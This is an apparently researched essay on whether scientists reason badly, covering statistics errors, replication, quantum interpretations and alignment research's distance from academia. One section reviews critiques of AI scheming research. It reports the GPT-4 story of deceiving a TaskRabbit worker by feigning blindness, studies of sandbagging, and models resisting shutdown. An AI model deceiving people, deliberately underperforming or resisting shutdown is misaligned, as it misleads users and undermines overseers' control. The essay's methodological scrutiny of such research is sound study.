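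García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the study's design may have produced this result artificially, and that accepting some of the statements doesn't prove a misunderstanding. One of the six statements, for example, was that we can be 95% confident that the true mean lies inside the reported interval, which many people would take as a loose paraphrase of the definition. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) had answered a similar criticism in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, arguing that nothing in the data suggests respondents had a correct reading in mind.

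The dispute is partly about wording, but researchers also draw wrong conclusions. Lytsy and colleagues describe an experiment in which published researchers compared two studies with similar results. Among those who saw confidence intervals and interpreted them without mentioning significance, 94.7% recognised the similarity, compared with only 40% of those who mentioned significance. In this case, the standard technique of significance testing seems to have made people reason worse.

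Some of these mistakes come from scientists' training. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of Statistical Significance*, the vast majority of 30 introductory psychology textbooks defined or explained statistical significance inaccurately. Researchers who study these errors also make them. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found several questionnaires whose official answers were wrong or doubtful.

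This evidence gives considerable support to Yudkowsky's claim that many scientists lack skills he thinks they need, at least in psychology and medicine. It gives weaker support to his explanation, that the profession taught its statistical routines and omitted something harder, because these researchers often hadn't mastered the routines.

### What failed replications reveal

If researchers misjudge their evidence, other people should have trouble repeating their findings. In the largest recent test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They obtained a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims and, counting each paper once, for 49.3% of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in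 the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small replication samples are not the main reason for the failures.

The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 measures the team used. A failed replication can also miss a real effect, or differ from the original in a way nobody realised was important. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* adds that calling a rate low requires saying what rate would be acceptable. Fields that test unlikely ideas should expect many of them to fail.

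A failure also doesn't have to reflect poor reasoning. In the invented example above, 36% of the positive findings were false although every experimenter had followed the rules. If journals accept only positive results, readers will see the 45 false alarms but not the 855 false hypotheses that the tests correctly failed to support. A scientist who understands this may still submit only positive results, because they advance a career. Tyner and colleagues found that 89.6% of the reported outcomes in a sample of 200 papers were significant, which suggests strong selection for positive results. Human behaviour also varies with place and time, so even careful researchers can find an effect that later disappears.

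The replication results therefore add little to Yudkowsky's case about individual scientists, since incentives and noisy subject matter could produce similar figures. The results give more support to his warning against treating what science permits as what a person should believe, because a reader who believed every positive finding in these journals would often have been wrong. Tyner and colleagues similarly write that the problem "is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence".

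### Physicists and many-worlds

Yudkowsky's main example was the failure of physicists to accept the many-worlds interpretation. Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and over 1,100 responded. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (July 2025) reported that 36% of respondents favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach that many courses teach. Another 17% thought quantum mechanics describes only what people know, and 15% chose many-worlds. Nature (2025) later said it had wrongly grouped many-worlds with another interpretation, consistent histories, so the many-worlds figure may be slightly too high.

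Many-worlds is a minority view in other polls too. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 35.7% of 1,675 respondents chose Copenhagen and 11% chose many-worlds. These polls were open to anyone willing to answer or had low response rates, so they don't give a precise figure for the profession. *The measurement problem, measured* (CERN Courier, 2025) found a variety of views in every generation, so younger physicists are not converging on an answer.

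The main interpretations of quantum mechanics contradict one another, so most physicists who named a favourite must have named a wrong one, but that doesn't make them irrational. If one physicist gives Copenhagen a probability of 40% and many-worlds 30%, and another reverses the two figures, they will name different favourites in a poll although they hardly disagree. The split would show widespread overconfidence if each camp were nearly certain, but only 24% of Nature's respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

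The physicists' other answers are better evidence for Yudkowsky. Some people who chose the same interpretation gave conflicting answers to follow-up questions about what it implied. The physicist Renato Renner concluded that many researchers use quantum theory without thinking much about its meaning. Support for Copenhagen was lower, at 20%, among respondents who had worked on the foundations of physics or on philosophy, though rejecting Copenhagen doesn't imply accepting many-worlds. Almost half of all respondents said physics departments pay too little attention to foundations, and 5% said they pay too much.

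An earlier poll supports the same conclusion. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) reports that Sivasundaram and Nielsen approached 1,234 physicists at eight universities in 2016, and that 36% of the 149 who replied had no preferred interpretation. Sivasundaram and Nielsen concluded that "only a minority of physicists are familiar with" the basic concepts of the subject (quoted in *Has Anything Changed?*, 2025).

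So Yudkowsky was right that most physicists had not reasoned their way to rejecting many-worlds. Many had hardly considered it. The polls can't show that they would accept it if they considered it carefully, and the specialists who have done so disagree, which is a reason for him to be less sure.

### Quantum consciousness and God

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed the theory of consciousness that Yudkowsky criticised. It requires wave functions to collapse physically, and few physicists favour theories of that sort. Such theories received about 4% of the votes in *Nature*'s survey. The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) reports that they received 6 of 81 votes at a 2024 conference on black holes.

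Direct evidence is limited. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a neuron's microtubules would last at most about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, far too briefly to affect thought. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with a much longer estimate. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported no sign of the faint radiation that a simple model of gravitational collapse predicts, which counts against that model but leaves others open. In 2024, an American team found that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic if they had received a drug that binds to microtubules. This result is expected under the theory, but also under any account in which microtubules help anaesthetics work. Neither experiment found a superposition processing information in a neuron.

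The evidence counts against Penrose but is not decisive. It barely affects Yudkowsky's argument, because he had said that even a successful prediction would leave consciousness unexplained.

His remark that half of all scientists "believe they believe in God" is easier to check. In 2009 the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and found that 33% believed in God and another 18% in a universal spirit or higher power. His "half" is accurate only if both groups count, and only for American scientists. In a 1998 survey of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, Edward Larson and Larry Witham found that about 7% believed in a personal God.

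Surveys can't show whether the believers reasoned badly, but they might show whether religion affects scientists' judgement on other subjects. In Nature's poll, religion seemed to make little difference to which quantum interpretation people chose, though too few respondents answered the question about religion to be sure. Yudkowsky's figure is roughly defensible, but it adds little to his case.

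### Can people learn to do better?

Scott Alexander's claim that clear thinking is a learnable skill has some experimental support. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a short lesson on the law of large numbers, the rule that bigger samples are more reliable, improved people's reasoning about everyday problems. Training with examples from one subject improved reasoning about other subjects just as much. The choice of lesson matters. A whole university course in formal logic did not improve people's results on a standard test of "if–then" reasoning, but brief instruction on how obligations work did.

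Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, also taught people the law of large numbers, with less encouraging results. They reasoned more analytically afterwards, but the training eliminated bias only in their written justifications. People may learn to give better reasons for a judgement without changing the judgement itself.

Forecasting avoids that difficulty, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead, entered thousands of volunteers in a US government tournament on questions about world politics. The project randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour and taught them to begin with how often similar events have happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases.

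The organisers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecaster's probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Over four years, trained forecasters scored between 6% and 11% better than untrained ones. Raising a forecast from 55% to 57% for an event that then occurs improves the score by about 9%. The gain is small but remarkable for an hour of training, and because forecasters were assigned to the training at random, it is hard to attribute the gain to anything else.

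It is also the best evidence for the hope behind Yudkowsky's post. The lessons resemble the ones he thought scientists were missing, and the forecasters had to use them before the answers were known. But most of the questions had answers within months, so participants could learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such quick feedback on cryonics or the long-run effects of AI, and the tournament can't show that the gain would persist without it.

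Rationalists have less evidence that their own teaching works. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit rationalists founded in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. For a study it published in 2015, the center surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year later, and they reported improvements in areas such as well-being. The study had no control group and relied mainly on self-reports. People who sign up may already be trying to change their lives, and some would have reported improvements without attending.

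## How alignment researchers treat universities and peer review

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend, grew largely out of Yudkowsky's early work. Alignment researchers have done much of their work outside universities and have often published without peer review. Yudkowsky also told his readers that scientists reason badly, but that does not necessarily explain why these researchers have worked this way.

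### From poor training to bad incentives

LessWrong offers newcomers a short, six-part selection from the Sequences. The introduction to the fourth part, *Science Isn't Enough*, calls the scientific method far better than what came before but still "crude, inefficient, and inadequate" to save a researcher from years of doomed work. Yudkowsky drew this lesson from his own theory about microtubules. The introduction leaves out his accusation that many scientists use the method badly.

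In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky shifted the blame to incentives. He argued that a field full of capable people can neglect an obvious question because those who could answer it gain nothing by doing so, because the people in charge can't tell good advice from bad, or because the system is broken in so many places that nobody can fix it alone. One of his examples was his wife's winter depression. Ordinary light boxes had not cured it and he could find no study of much stronger lighting, so he filled their home with bulbs. If he is right about incentives, better training would change little, because well-trained researchers would face the same rewards. Incentives also explain failed replications better than the 2008 post does.

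John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, emphasizes researchers' ability. He describes a "median researcher problem", in which roughly average researchers decide which ideas spread through a field because there are so many of them. If 10 people in a field of 100 can spot a certain statistical error, the other 90 can still make a paper containing it famous. In a group of 20 where 15 can spot the error, the paper won't spread. Wentworth concludes that a small community of unusually able people can outdo a whole field, that the field will mostly fail to notice, and that LessWrong looks like such a community. As evidence, he points out that some psychologists warned about bad statistics long before the replication crisis and their colleagues carried on as before.

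Several commenters objected. One said that any story ending with "our ingroup is smarter than everyone else" should count as self-serving until shown otherwise. The same commenter added that universities also have many clever people who know statistics, and that nobody on LessWrong has to run a randomised trial before airing a pet theory. Another worried less about fields that have a replication crisis than about fields that could never have one because their claims are too vague to retest. This commenter thought LessWrong sometimes came close to being such a field.

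Others doubted that average researchers have so much power, since famous scientists and heads of laboratories set the standards. One remembered a researcher who had admitted, before the crisis, that the whole field had shaky foundations but that this was how the game was played. If many researchers knew and carried on, incentives explain more than ability does. Wentworth's evidence fits both explanations. His argument also depends on the small community being good at finding its own mistakes, but members who share an assumption are unlikely to catch an error in it, however able they are.

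### Why a forum and not a journal

The Alignment Forum, a members' site for alignment research run alongside LessWrong, opened in October 2018. Its founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have built a conference or a journal. They chose a website because they thought it could provide faster and more thorough peer review, help researchers in different organisations coordinate, and bring newcomers into the field, reasons that don't require a low opinion of scientists.

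Alignment researchers who bypass peer review now usually argue that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. The article is critical of the field, so the funding has not obviously made it more favourable, but much of its account of why researchers left academia comes from people inside the field.

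Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. Reviewing is hard, unpaid work, and overworked academics pass it to ChatGPT so often that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has published a statement condemning the practice.

These are good reasons to release a result before anyone has reviewed it, which machine learning researchers of every outlook now do by posting preprints. They are weaker reasons for never sending it to reviewers, because a researcher can post a preprint and still submit the paper. Some kinds of review are also getting much faster. The 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions a clearly labelled AI review, in under 24 hours and for less than a dollar per paper. Survey participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. About half of the reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would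 catch, so it did not replace human reviewers, but researchers no longer have to wait at least three months for detailed criticism.

Forum readers can criticise work within hours, but they choose what to criticise. A provocative post may attract dozens of expert objections while a long proof gets none. A journal editor can ask a specialist to check the proof even if nobody would otherwise read it.

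### Reasons for staying outside

According to Transformer, David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, wrote in a 2023 LessWrong post that alignment researchers outside universities tend to give three reasons when asked why they don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are busy with other things "and nobody wants to". Krueger didn't say how many people told him this. If his impression is right, some researchers avoid peer review because it is unfamiliar and dull, and their stated concern about speed is partly an excuse.

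Researchers have a poor reason to skip peer review if it is only that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, because a reviewer is most useful when he knows something the author's friends don't. Specialists in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from natural language processing could have pointed out those methods.

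Outsiders have trouble joining the forum. They must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a job in alignment is not enough. This keeps out a lot of bad writing, but it also means that an academic who thinks LessWrong is mistaken has to win its approval before becoming a member. Krueger warned that some established academics conclude from the site's more confident claims, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", that its users know too little to recognize their own ignorance.

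Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this culture in a paper for the journal *First Monday*. They analysed forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's recruitment and research strengthen each other. A student might meet the ideas in a university club, get career advice from people who hold them, and then write papers for the same people to read.

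In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the study. Ahmed said she and her co-authors began it in 2022 to see how a tight-knit group would use its new influence. At the time, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. Ahmed thought such professors often saw it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She also reported forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

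The study explains how a set of beliefs can spread without much outside criticism, but it doesn't compare the community it describes with any other. Economists also train, fund and review one another, so the study can't show that alignment researchers are unusually insular, and it doesn't show that their beliefs are false. Reviewers elsewhere raised a similar objection to other papers in the same special issue. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that they had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too ready to generalise. He answered that the papers relied on historical and sociological evidence. The editors then had the authors review one another's work, because they thought the usual venues discouraged criticism of powerful people in AI. Alignment researchers had also set up their own forum partly because the usual venues did not suit them. Both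 arrangements have the weakness that the reviewers are likely to be sympathetic.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticizes research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Most or all of the twelve researchers who wrote it were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

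A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded such combinations without calculating how often sensible ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives in Africa. But when Terrace recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of pleas for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

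Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Some studies also lack suitable controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did so, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocuous version, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that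 another is better. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, the conflicting instructions explain the result and there is no need to assume a wish to survive.

They also objected to words such as "pretending", which imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments had not established, and to the lack of any agreed theory of what would count as scheming. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed. A small, overlapping group had written most of these studies, and its members already believed that very powerful AI might arrive soon, so the critics saw a risk of groupthink. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger of scheming seriously, and they praised the field for releasing its code and data.

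The comparison favours universities less than it may seem to. The leading ape-language researchers were academics who fooled themselves for years despite their training, which is the sort of failure Yudkowsky had complained about. Terrace, who worked in the field himself, exposed the mistake by counting. That suggests alignment research needs controls and careful counting even more than journals, although a good reviewer would ask for controls and counting too.

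One researcher who does adversarial testing replied that controls matter less in this work, because the tester is trying to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its specification", and a single counterexample is enough. This is a fair answer if the purpose is to warn users about what a model can do. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how often the model would do it in ordinary use, because what the counterexample shows about ordinary use depends on how far the test pushed the model.

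*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism. It says that the experiments are too unlike real conditions, often lack hypotheses, and should separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. It recommends monitoring real incidents, which would avoid contrived scenarios. It still concludes that the research points to concerning behaviour. It notes that some of the critics had designed and run scheming experiments themselves, so the field was not as closed to criticism as the word "groupthink" suggests.

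### A journal for alignment

In 2026 a group of researchers announced a compromise, a peer-reviewed journal designed to work faster than existing ones. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, reported on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, the journal's website listed no published papers and four under review, which had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

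The journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early. An early version of the plan offered $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived ahead of a four-week deadline. A satisfactory review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, and thought this reasonable because a typical American research paper costs at least $50,000 to produce. They admitted that outsiders might see the payments as one more way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

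They had already tried smaller payments at a conference in 2025. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors' replies, perhaps because the payments did not reward speed at that stage.

Each accepted paper will also carry a reviewer's short account of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The founders first called this a "reviewer abstract" and now call it a review summary. Readers of an ordinary journal learn only that a paper passed, although its reviewers may have spent days finding its weaknesses. Authors can argue about the summary's wording, but if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they must accept it or withdraw the paper. This addresses part of the complaint about scheming research, because readers would see the reviewer's caveats next to the authors' claims.

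However, the journal may not review the work that most needs peer review. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, it welcomes rigorous experiments on misalignment but will decline, without review, tests of what models can do or tend to do unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance. Many of the scheming studies were tests of that kind. The journal is mainly for theory, which its founders think machine learning conferences serve badly because their reviewers prefer better benchmark scores and often lack the right background.

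Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as researchers from independent alignment organisations. Marcus Hutter, one of its advisers, based a mathematical model of general intelligence on Solomonoff induction, so academics have long worked on at least some of the ideas Yudkowsky thought scientists lacked. General science journals have also published some alignment findings. In January 2026 *Nature* published a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

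### What caused the distance?

Yudkowsky had been working outside the universities for years before the 2008 posts, so they can't have started the separation. A few academics took up the subject too. Nick Bostrom at Oxford published a philosophy paper on it in 2003, and Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016.

Most academics stayed away from alignment research. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently academics considered alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Anyone who wanted to study alignment in those years would have found few supervisors and few sympathetic reviewers, whatever they thought of scientists' reasoning. This probably explains much of the early distance between alignment researchers and universities.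 Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, so it explains less of the distance today.

Money and computing power matter more today. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no university department can afford. Companies also keep their best models closed, and Krueger says that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Cost and restricted access explain why experiments on large models moved out of universities. The shortage of suitable reviewers might explain why theorists, who don't need large models, would avoid journals.

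Most machine learning researchers have no connection with the rationalist community, yet they too have moved into companies and come to rely on preprints. Yudkowsky's opinion of scientists is therefore not needed to explain why alignment researchers have done the same. It could help explain what is specific to alignment, such as the preference for a members' forum and the confidence that a small group can outdo a whole field. Wentworth's argument shows that this confidence exists on LessWrong, but not that it led anyone to avoid a university.

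Researchers' testimony offers little support for a direct link. Transformer reports that many prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, and his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping to bring them into the field. None of the researchers it quotes mentions *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* or says that scientists' poor reasoning was a reason to work elsewhere. This is only weak evidence against an influence, because people can absorb an attitude without remembering where they read it, and researchers speaking to a journalist may cite urgency because it is more polite than criticizing how academics think.

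Short timelines more plausibly explain how Yudkowsky influenced the field's habits. He spent years arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a reader who came to believe that this might happen soon would have a reason to skip a three-month review, even if they thought very highly of scientists. If that is why alignment researchers avoid journals, Yudkowsky's arguments about AI helped keep them away, and the 2008 post had little to do with it.
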